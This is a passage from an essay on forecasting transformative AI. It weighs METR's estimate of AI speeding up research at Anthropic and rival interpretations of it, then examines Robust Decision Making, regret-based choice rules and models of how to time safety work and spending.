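METR also checked Anthropic's public statements. According to KSL, METR thought the company's August risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

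### How surprising the result was

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a speed-up due to AI alone, which they put at 1.7 times the historical pace. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since the pace rose by 90% and 80% of that is a 72% rise. They estimated that this speed-up put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

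Mowshowitz was less surprised and made only minor changes to his views, because people inside the laboratories had long been saying that progress was fast. He notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR's report. The analyst Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Two people can read the same report and reasonably revise their forecasts by different amounts. Anyone who had already revised theirs because of the system card should not give METR's result full weight, since they would be counting some of the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project had more reason to revise its forecast, since its last one came before both documents.

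### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts with the two sources of effective compute, training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose algorithms used to supply half of the total, so that each source contributed one unit of progress in an ordinary year. Doubling the total to four units would require three from algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to triple. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, their progress would have to rise by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a factor of two to three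 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Her next step concerns experiments. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so tripling effort takes nine times the labour. Her range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine.

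Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at the new pace. Accounting for several months of this effect, she guesses that the uplift needed today is about ten, and she calls that guess very uncertain.

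Cotra compares an uplift of ten to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the office. This is a larger speedup than a tenfold increase in staff would give, because people get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. This table applies the steps that come before the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, with algorithms assumed to account for half of earlier progress.

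| Acceleration to explain | Experiment compute | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | On trend | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2 times | Twice trend | 3 times | 4.5 times |
| 1.7 times | On trend | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.7 times | Twice trend | 2.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.3 times | On trend | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

METR would not be surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence fits anything from a modest uplift to a large one. Cotra finds it striking that her figure is close to the 12 times reported by Anthropic's staff, but the match is weak evidence if METR is right about the polls. Earlier in the year, METR's Thomas Kwa had looked instead at how much code Anthropic's staff were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. He concluded that each researcher's uplift was plausibly above two times, and some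 of his colleagues disagreed even with that.

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### Keeping only the runs that fit

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with a randomly drawn value for every uncertain parameter. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged but discarded every run that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in November 2026. They took their forecast dates from the remaining runs.

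Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs of the model had a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The authors kept only those runs, and their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because runs selected only for their speed in November had usually accelerated more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

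The authors compared this with several simpler methods. All of these dates are for a Superhuman AI Researcher and assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model runs matching November's speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
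| Self-reported labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is a sound way to find what a model implies given a new fact, and it can also show which combinations of parameters are compatible with that fact. The surviving runs tended to have AI with better research taste than the authors had expected. In the median case, the AI's taste matched a typical human researcher's by September 2026, which is partly why these runs reach the milestone so soon.

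That doesn't fit very well with other evidence available to outsiders. In the statement that ETV Bharat carried, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. In a separate test later in November, METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Neither point settles how good AI is at choosing experiments, but both give some reason to doubt the February 2027 date.

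Filtering can't show that the model is right. Every surviving run shares the model's structure, so none can include an explanation that the structure leaves out. If part of the speed-up came from a burst of experiment compute, for example, the filtered model will attribute that part to AI and project it forward. The surviving runs also come from the edge of the original distribution, where there was the least reason to choose the parameter values carefully. And the filter uses a single target of 1.7, although METR's range for the overall acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3.

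A forecaster who filters a model's runs and then adopts the result still gives that model all of the weight, even though it has just predicted badly. The forecaster should instead filter each model, then weight the models by how well they predicted the surprise. Suppose that credence in model A has fallen to 55%, that its filtered runs give a 90% chance of the milestone in 2027, and that the rival model gives 30%. Blending them gives about 63%.

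The forecasters compared the filtered runs with the simple extrapolations and looked for explanations of the miss, including new parameter values and changes to the model, instead of simply adopting February 2027. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The simple extrapolations offer limited reassurance because most of them use the same recent data from Anthropic, and those would all be wrong if the data are misleading.

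### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A forecaster can move the date of automated AI research much earlier without concluding that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson updated strongly towards early automation because AI is already speeding up research more than he had thought, and is also improving faster. He updated only moderately on whether an explosion would follow.

His question is whether AI can keep accelerating its own development with a fixed supply of compute. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

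1. A better model, as measured by the ECI, supplies more research labour.
2. More research labour produces more research effort in total.
3. More research effort produces a better model.

Progress accelerates only if each pass through this loop yields a larger gain than the last. Hypothetical gains of 1, 1.2 and 1.44 would lead to an explosion, while gains of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 would shrink toward zero. A single weak stage in the loop can turn growing gains into shrinking ones.

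Davidson now thinks a given improvement in models adds much more research labour than he used to believe. According to METR, AI added a great deal of research labour while scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He had expected that much extra labour to require a larger rise in scores.

Compute could limit how much extra labour increases total effort, and the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against only the most extreme version of that worry. Compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and one doubling is too small to show whether it will. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, and researchers could not discover those without more training compute.

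Davidson thinks the link from effort to better models is slightly stronger too, because progress seems to have become easier for reasons other than AI. Sceptics who disbelieve the staff surveys still need to update. If they accept that progress has doubled but doubt that AI labour caused it, they have to believe either that research effort yields more than people thought or that some other input grew faster.

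He ends up less bullish than Lifland and colleagues, and thinks it is still uncertain whether the loop will accelerate. Even if it doesn't, he expects AI progress to be much faster once AI does all the research.

### Reasons to update less

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people revised their forecasts too much. He first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR's findings, but changed his mind after more thought and new evidence.

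Tadepalli's most important empirical objection is to Cotra's assumption that experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas, stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli thinks it very unlikely that experiment compute stayed on trend, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Using a model by Greenblatt, he finds that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no further help from AI. The simple formula above gives nearly the same answer. Research effort rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and if algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of progress, overall progress becomes 1.21 to 1.28 times as fast.

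This is a serious gap in the public case for a tenfold uplift. In the table above, twice the experiment compute halves the labour uplift required. The gap is less damaging to METR's 80%, because METR looked at experiment compute when it searched for bottlenecks and may have allowed for it in the redacted analysis. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the resulting progress indirectly. The distinction between direct and indirect effects still matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep doubling the share of its compute that goes to experiments. McCandlish promised that, in the weeks after METR's report, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress. A figure for experiment compute in that analysis would do more to settle this dispute than another staff survey.

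Tadepalli also finds the claimed uplift implausible. His explainer had used a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher, which gave an overall acceleration from AI of about 1.6 times. He later worked out that, with a speed-up that large, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to giving up its best models. The 98% figure means that making every researcher seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

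He compares this with OpenAI's survey, in which researchers would give up far less to keep their AI tools. Under the same assumptions, their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would accelerate overall progress by 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much.

The OpenAI figures don't quite support that conclusion. They measure the advantage of current models over GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so they leave out the help GPT-5.2 gave. They also describe OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and OpenAI reported a smaller acceleration. Still, asking people what they would give up seems better than asking them to estimate a multiple, and nobody has published Anthropic's answers to that question.

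His next argument concerns Google DeepMind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger internal models to keep those companies ahead of it. Then DeepMind's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance now decides who leads, a company with less of it should not have caught up. He grants that Anthropic may still be ahead with unreleased models. Google also has other advantages that could make up for weaker AI assistance, so its progress is better evidence that AI uplift isn't decisive than that it isn't large.

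Tadepalli's remaining objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. The assessment concerns AI research and doesn't cover whether an AI that is superhuman at such research would soon surpass experts in every other field. People with late timelines usually doubt that it would. They expect progress in other fields to be held up by a need for data that laboratories can't generate themselves, or to stall on work where success is hard to define. The assessment therefore gave them no reason to change their view on 5 November.

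Lifland and colleagues partly allow for this by giving Top-Expert-Dominating AI a lower chance of arriving before 2028 than a Superhuman AI Researcher. But a 35–65% chance still implies that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would often follow within months. That implication rests on the structure of their model, and METR's report does not measure this step. A planner who accepts the report in full therefore has good reason to bring forward the date for automated AI research, but much less reason to bring forward the date for transformative AI by the same amount.

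## Testing plans against many futures

Even after revising a forecast, a planner has to choose a plan while the plausible dates for transformative AI still run from next year to the middle of the century. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for comparing plans across a range like that without first agreeing how likely each date is. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000. RDM analysts start with a set of plans and look for the futures in which each one would fail, rather than starting with a forecast and looking for the plan that suits it best, as most planners do.

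### The procedure

RDM combines two older techniques with a lot of computing. In scenario planning, an organisation writes a few detailed stories about the future and prepares for each. In assumption-based planning, it lists the assumptions that would make its plan fail if they proved false. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical assessment of RDM, cites a guide to scenario planning that recommends only two or three stories to keep the exercise manageable, but a computer can handle thousands.

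Suppose a charitable funder is deciding whether to pay for doctorates in AI alignment. An RDM analysis would go like this:

1. The people involved list the uncertainties they can't control (such as the arrival date), their options, the causal relations that lead from options to results, and their measures of success. They can keep several measures without agreeing which matters most.
2. Analysts give each uncertainty a range of values, often after consulting the people affected. A computer then runs every option through a large number of combinations.
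3. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails. Ideally they find a short description that covers most of the failures, such as "AI arrives before 2031 and a researcher takes more than four years to train".
4. They try to repair the plan, perhaps by adding six-month fellowships to the doctorates, and run it again.
5. They set out what each remaining plan gains and gives up, and the funder chooses.

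RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* draws this as a loop, in which repairing a plan means going back to the first step. Decision-makers repeat the loop until they settle on a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures.

In the third step of RDM, analysts derive scenarios by finding the futures in which a plan fails. The main advantage over ordinary scenario planning is that they don't have to guess at the start which scenarios will matter, though they still choose which uncertainties go into the model.

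### Carbon taxes and subsidies

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application to climate policy. In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together in a simulated economy where many different people and firms decided how much energy to use and influenced one another's later choices.

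Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, 280 parts per million. Others had only a plausible range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs. There were too many combinations to run them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and held the others at their averages.

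Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by its regret, the gap between what it achieved in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became much more cost-effective as their use grew or people had to learn about them by adopting them. Treating the futures as equally likely, they also found that the combination was preferable when high climate damages and an economy meeting these conditions were both at least moderately probable.

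In the last step, analysts go back to the full set of combinations and look for counterexamples. If they find one, they can design a new policy or narrow the ranges, then repeat the process.

This result shows what people who disagree about subsidies need to find out, such as whether buyers learn from adopting a technology. It depends on the simulated economy being roughly right, and it doesn't show which policy is best or that a government following the advice would have done better.

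### What has been tried for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of plans for advanced AI. The AI Futures Model already simulates many futures with different inputs, but it produces dates and doesn't compare plans. To test plans with it, someone would have to add an estimate of how much each plan helps in each future.

That is much harder for AI than for carbon taxes. Robalino and Lempert could draw on decades of research into energy use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), finds no validated model that links AI's technical abilities to its effects on society. Nobody has measured how much an extra alignment researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe.

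*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* uses a simpler kind of scenario analysis, comparing strategies across three hand-built scenarios for when AI research becomes fully automated. It finds many strategies useful in more than one scenario. For example, work aimed at early arrival also builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI came later. Work aimed at late arrival is less reliably useful if AI comes early, since some of it has to start now but produces results only later.

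Sarma and colleagues also cite wargames that RAND ran in 2024, in which participants responded to the arrival of AGI. The participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This is a good reason to test a plan against several possible arrival dates, even if the only tool available is a table.

### A table with three dates

The invented payoffs below show how much three plans would achieve, on an arbitrary scale, if transformative AI arrived in 2028, 2032 or 2040. The crash programme spends everything on work that can be used within two years. The field-building plan trains researchers and founds institutes. The mixed plan does some of both.

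| Plan | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Field-building | 0 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 7 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

The best possible results are 10 in 2028, 8 in 2032 and 14 in 2040. The crash programme's largest regret is 11, in 2040, when it achieves 3 and field-building would have achieved 14. Field-building's largest regret is 10, in 2028, when it achieves nothing. The mixed plan falls short of the best result by 3 in 2028 and by 4 in 2040.

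The mixed plan could have come from the repair step. Field-building fails if AI arrives early, so the planner moves some of the money into faster work. The repair adds 7 points in 2028, changes nothing in 2032 and subtracts 4 in 2040.

Whether this is a good trade on average depends on the chance of early arrival. Call that chance *p*, and split the rest equally between the two later dates. The expected values are then:

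- crash programme: 10*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*)
- field-building: 11(1 − *p*)
- mixed plan: 7*p* + 9(1 − *p*)

| Chance of arrival in 2028 | Crash programme | Field-building | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | **8.8** | 8.6 |
| 25% | 5.9 | 8.3 | **8.5** |
| 40% | 6.7 | 6.6 | **8.2** |
| 70% | **8.4** | 3.3 | 7.6 |

The mixed plan has the highest expected value when *p* is between about 22% and 60%. Field-building does better below that range, and the crash programme does better above it. Two planners who put the chance of early arrival at 25% and 55% can therefore agree on the mixed plan without resolving their disagreement about the forecast.

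### Averages, regrets and thresholds

People who accept every number in the first table can still disagree about how to choose from it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate change, would still use expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values", which has the advantage of using whatever the planner knows about the dates, even if that is not much.

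The usual objection is that a plan chosen on a best guess may do terribly under another guess that the evidence doesn't rule out. In an earlier section, the invented forecasters' average chance of early arrival fell from 25% to 20% when a fourth joined them. That drop is enough to switch the choice here from the mixed plan to field-building. The switch gains only 0.2 points if the true chance is 20%, but loses 1.6 if it is 40%. Planners who use expected value should at least work out how much they could lose by being wrong about *p*.

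Another rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. It leads to the mixed plan and requires no probabilities. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Lempert and his co-authors recommended measuring regret partly because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. It is understandable for a minister to want this, but it isn't obviously a good reason to choose one way of spending money over another.

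In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that one common mistake is to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. In the example, for instance, minimising regret would still mean choosing the mixed plan, with an expected value of 7.1, over the crash programme, with 9.7, even if early arrival were 95% certain. This is because the rule gives full weight to the regret in the 2040 case, which would almost certainly never occur.

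Ord's objection applies to judging plans by their single worst regret, not to every use of regret. If a planner instead averages the regrets using probabilities, the ranking always matches the one expected value gives, because the best possible result in each future is the same whichever plan is being scored. At *p* = 40%, the average regrets are 3.9 for the crash programme, 4.0 for field-building and 2.4 for the mixed plan.

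In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ord prefers that people respond to uncertainty by specialising, so that the community as a whole holds a balanced portfolio. Three organisations could each follow a different plan and between them cover all three dates, whereas the worst-regret rule would push every one of them towards the middle.

A plan's largest regret can also depend on plans that nobody will carry out. An emergency plan might achieve 20 if AI arrives in 2028 and nothing otherwise. Adding it to the table raises the best result for 2028 to 20, so the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 13 and field-building's to 20. The crash programme's is still 11, and the emergency plan's is 14. Under the rule, the crash programme is now the best choice, although no payoff in the original table has changed. The emergency plan might have the highest expected value, but adding it would not change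 how the original plans rank by expected value.

**Robust satisficing** is the rule most closely associated with RDM. It picks the plan that is good enough in the widest range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. If "good enough" means at least 6 points, the mixed plan passes at all three dates and each of the others passes at two. If it means at least 8, field-building and the mixed plan tie. The result depends heavily on the threshold, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small a regret has to be to count as small.

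They also argue that the rule may rely on probabilities, even though it is meant to avoid them. To say that a plan succeeds in a wide range of futures, an analyst has to count or weigh the futures, and counting each date once has much the same effect as calling the dates equally likely. At a threshold of 6, the crash programme and field-building each pass at two dates out of three. If the analyst splits the last date into 2040 and 2050, with the same payoffs, field-building passes at three out of four.

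One possible reply is to count probability distributions instead of futures. None of the distributions has to be true, so a count of them needn't be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on RDM often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a true distribution exists. The reply doesn't apply when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

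They defend satisficing by comparing the choice to an election in which each plausible probability distribution has a vote. In an ordinary election, similar candidates can split the vote. If 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, but two versions of it get 30% each, a plain tax wins with 40%. With approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so both versions can get the full 60%.

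The example shows the same pattern. If each value of *p* from zero to 100% counts equally as a vote for the plan with the highest expected value, the crash programme wins with 40% of the vote, just ahead of the mixed plan with 38%. If each value instead counts as a vote for every plan with an expected value of at least 7, the mixed plan gets 100% approval, the crash programme 55% and field-building 36%.

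This defence only works if the threshold is fixed. RDM analysts usually define a satisfactory result by its regret, so adding an option can change which existing options pass. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, especially where the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. Even then, they think another voting method, one without a threshold, might do better. They reach no firm verdict on the rule, and they note that RDM is too new to have a track record on long-term policy, so the case for it has to rest on argument.

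For AI, it seems best to calculate expected values over a range of probabilities and to check separately whether each plan meets a fixed minimum. Regrets are a poor basis for the final choice, but they are still worth calculating because they show in which future a plan falls furthest short of the best available one, and therefore where to try a repair. Lempert and his co-authors might not object much, since they have written that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider and doesn't determine the best strategy.

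### The April 2026 review

Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan. Those planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, particularly ones nobody has prepared for, and plan a response without waiting for agreement on the odds. The review recommends adding early arrival of AGI to those scenarios.

The review brings together surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. It isn't a systematic review, and much of what it covers appeared on blogs and forums rather than in journals. Large language models wrote most of the text between October and December 2025, from outlines by the lead researcher. Reviewers caught outdated facts and references to papers that didn't exist, and each co-author checked every citation. The review is best read as a guide to the arguments,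 since it includes no new data and doesn't calculate how any plan would perform.

Several of the gaps it finds would also weaken an RDM analysis:

- Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them.
- Some benchmarks have ties to the companies they measure. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.
- Economists have had little part in AI forecasting, so the path from a capable model to a changed economy is mostly guesswork.
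- Forecasts rarely say how a decision would change the odds, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know.

The review rates trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as its most reliable signals. It rates specific dates low. The high rating for the shift is a little generous because, although Sarma and colleagues call the methods behind it independent, they also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

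Some policies depend more than others on when transformative AI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late. Other investments should be worthwhile in either case. Governments can invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their progress, and forums for international coordination. Laboratories can invest in safety research and evaluation, and funders can invest in better forecasting and measurement. These investments build general capacity, so they should keep some value even if a new kind of AI replaces today's.

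One argument for starting early is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues also point out that money spent on preparation isn't available for present problems, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies or discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was missed. The argument could also justify almost any precaution, because a planner can always point to a possible catastrophe. They conclude that planners should look for actions that would be useful in many futures.

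But the review never tests its recommended investments against those futures. It warns that if AI arrives within the next few years, as some company leaders expect, many of the preparations may not mature in time, which suggests that some of the investments would fail. Sarma and colleagues say that most of their research agenda wouldn't matter under the shortest timelines. They present it anyway because building forecasting infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary would do far less harm than not having it when it is needed, and they advise starting immediately on whatever can be done quickly.

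This is sensible advice, but it means that calling the whole list "robust" goes too far. Like field-building in the table, a new government evaluation team that needs five years to become useful achieves nothing in 2028. Lending experienced evaluators to an existing team might help within months. Both count as building evaluation capacity, so a planner has to test the specific project and its lead time.

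### How a test can mislead

Leaving out a future matters most when including it would have changed the choice. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that AI investment and progress will continue. They mention that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could bring a long stagnation, but they don't develop that scenario. If the table had a fourth column for stagnation, with invented payoffs of 1 for the crash programme, 22 for field-building and 11 for the mixed plan, the mixed plan's largest regret would rise from 4 to 11. Field-building's would stay at 10, so the worst-regret rule would choose field-building.

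The missing uncertainty might be something other than a date. For example, every payoff in the table assumes that AI companies will use the research. If they ignore it, all three plans could fail in the 2028, 2032 and 2040 futures. Adding more dates wouldn't reveal this, because testing plans against even thousands of futures can't expose a wrong assumption that all of those futures share.

**Invented payoffs** can determine which plan wins. The mixed plan achieves 7, 8 and 10, but averaging the other two plans would give 5, 7 and 8.5. Those higher payoffs are justified only if the two kinds of work help each other, or if the first money spent on each does the most good. That may be true. Without this bonus, the 22–60% range in which the mixed plan has the highest expected value would disappear, because an average can't beat both of the things it averages. The worst-regret rule would still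 choose the mixed plan, with a largest regret of 5.5, so a planner using only that rule might not notice how much depended on the bonus. Anyone presenting such a table should show how the results change when the payoffs vary, as well as when the dates do.

A plan can also pass as robust because the threshold is too low. A cautious plan that scores 6 in all three futures would meet a threshold of 6, even though the mixed plan scores higher in each. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as a minimum requirement and then discarding any plan that another beats in every future.

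A plan can have a small regret and still fail badly if every other plan fails too. Suppose AI arrives in 2027, when the crash programme achieves 1 and the other plans achieve nothing. No plan's regret is more than 1, so adding that future wouldn't change the plans' largest regrets, even though every plan fails in it. Mogensen and Thorstad make the same point about a runaway greenhouse effect, which would still be a catastrophe if nothing could have prevented it.

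With a fixed minimum, the planner would see the failure and look for other options. One might be to delay the arrival of dangerous AI. The table can't represent this option because it treats the arrival date as outside the planner's control. An analysis that included it would have to account for how each plan changes the probability of each date, as well as what the plan achieves at that date.

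## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Most projects meant to prepare for transformative AI have to take effect before it arrives. A planner choosing between a quick project and a slow one must therefore weigh what the slow one adds against the greater chance that it will come too late. The basic calculation is a sum over all the arrival dates that leave enough time for the project:

value = Σ *p*(*t*) × *l*(*t*) × *e*(*t*), for every *t* later than the lead time

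Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AI arrives at time *t*, *l*(*t*) is leverage (how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if AI arrives at that time), and *e*(*t*) is the project's effect by time *t*.

### Two projects and two forecasts

In an invented example, project X takes two years and yields 1, while project Y takes six years and yields 3. A cautious forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 30% chance within six. X then has a 90% chance of finishing before AI arrives, so its expected value is 0.9. Y has a 70% chance, so its expected value is 2.1. A bolder forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within six.

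| Forecast | Leverage | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Same at all dates | 0.9 | **2.1** |
| Bold | Same at all dates | 0.5 | **0.75** |
| Cautious | Triple between years two and six | 1.3 | **2.1** |
| Bold | Triple between years two and six | **1.0** | 0.75 |

With equal leverage, Y is the better choice even when it has a 75% chance of being too late. Extra leverage between years two and six helps only X, because Y isn't finished yet. For X to be the better choice, leverage in those years must be more than twice the later level under the bold forecast, and more than seven times under the cautious one. Two planners who agree about leverage could therefore still choose different projects because their forecasts differ.

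The comparison is too favorable to Y in one respect, because a team that finishes X after two years can start something else. Three projects like X in a row would also yield 3 by year six, with part of the benefit coming sooner. If the cautious forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival within four years, the series is worth 2.4, more than Y. Y is the better choice only if it achieves something that a series of short projects can't, or if good ideas for short projects soon run out. For example, if the second project yielded 0.5 and the third 0.25, the series would be worth only about 1.5.

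A slow project can also produce something useful before it ends. If Y yielded 0.5 after two years and the rest after six, it would be worth 1.1 in the last row of the table and would again beat a single X.

### Early work on timing

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) considers when to work on reducing risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

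Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a mistaken course does more good the sooner it happens, training is useful for the rest of a career, and an hour spent building a movement might bring in a hundred hours of other people's labour. Research that requires many successive steps may also need to start early, though Ord was least certain about this. He recommended putting more effort into direction, training and growth over the next decade, and leaving more of the specific research for later.

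When he was writing, experts in a survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the leading AI researchers among them gave even odds by 2050. The decade he discussed ended in 2024, and many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner than 25 years from now, so the same reasoning supports doing far more direct research today.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added an argument for working on early arrival. Only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many people will have time to prepare for AI that comes late. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each doubling adds the same amount. Under this assumption, an extra researcher does a tenth as much good on a problem that will receive ten times the resources.

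His first model compares a unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with a unit aimed at the 50 years after that. It multiplies three ratios, for which he used median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people could see more clearly what would help.
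- Late arrival would receive ten times the total resources.

The product is 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in everything done so far remains a 1% increase until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received. The median guess was that late arrival had received three times as much as early arrival. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

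Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and took them as weak support for more work on early arrival. The support is indeed weak, because the first model's result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest guess for each ratio, to 153, using the highest, although no single researcher necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest guesses. His early period also ran to 2035, which many planners would now call late.

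### Spending a fixed budget

A funder has to decide how fast to spend as well as what to support. Earlier writers on "patient philanthropy" had advised investing now to give more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision with an explicit probability distribution over AGI arrival dates. The funder prepares for AGI by paying for safety research and for influence over AI developers, and any unspent money grows. For each date, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the probability that things go well given the preparation so far, and then sums the results.

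The table shows roughly what share of their money funders should collectively have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, according to the model. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places.

| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

If safety is hard, funders should spend fastest when AGI is close, since savings have no time to grow, and slowest when it is far off. This is because the chance of success in the model follows an S-shaped curve: a small effort achieves almost nothing, but the chance rises steeply once the effort is large enough. If AGI is far off, funders can save until they can afford the larger effort.

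Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. They also found that the best schedule is usually only 5% to 15% better than just spending the investment returns. That gain is modest given how many of the model's inputs are guesses. The model also handles research by other people poorly, which matters most if AGI is decades away. The model seems to be better evidence that 3% was too low than that any particular rate is right.

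In the model, saving effort for late arrival was rarely the best choice when AGI was expected soon. It made sense mainly when there was little hope of success in the next few years and a few decades of preparation could raise the odds steeply.

### Ord's case for slow projects

In *Broad timelines*, Ord applies this kind of reasoning to his own career. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, he believed there was no time to write another. He now thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years a book takes, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. The loss is probably somewhat larger, because people go on reading a book for years after it comes out, and an arrival in year seven would cut that short.

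A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so a loss of this size may not change the ranking. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it stays the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He grants that direct work on AI safety has extra value because it is neglected now, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of being late.

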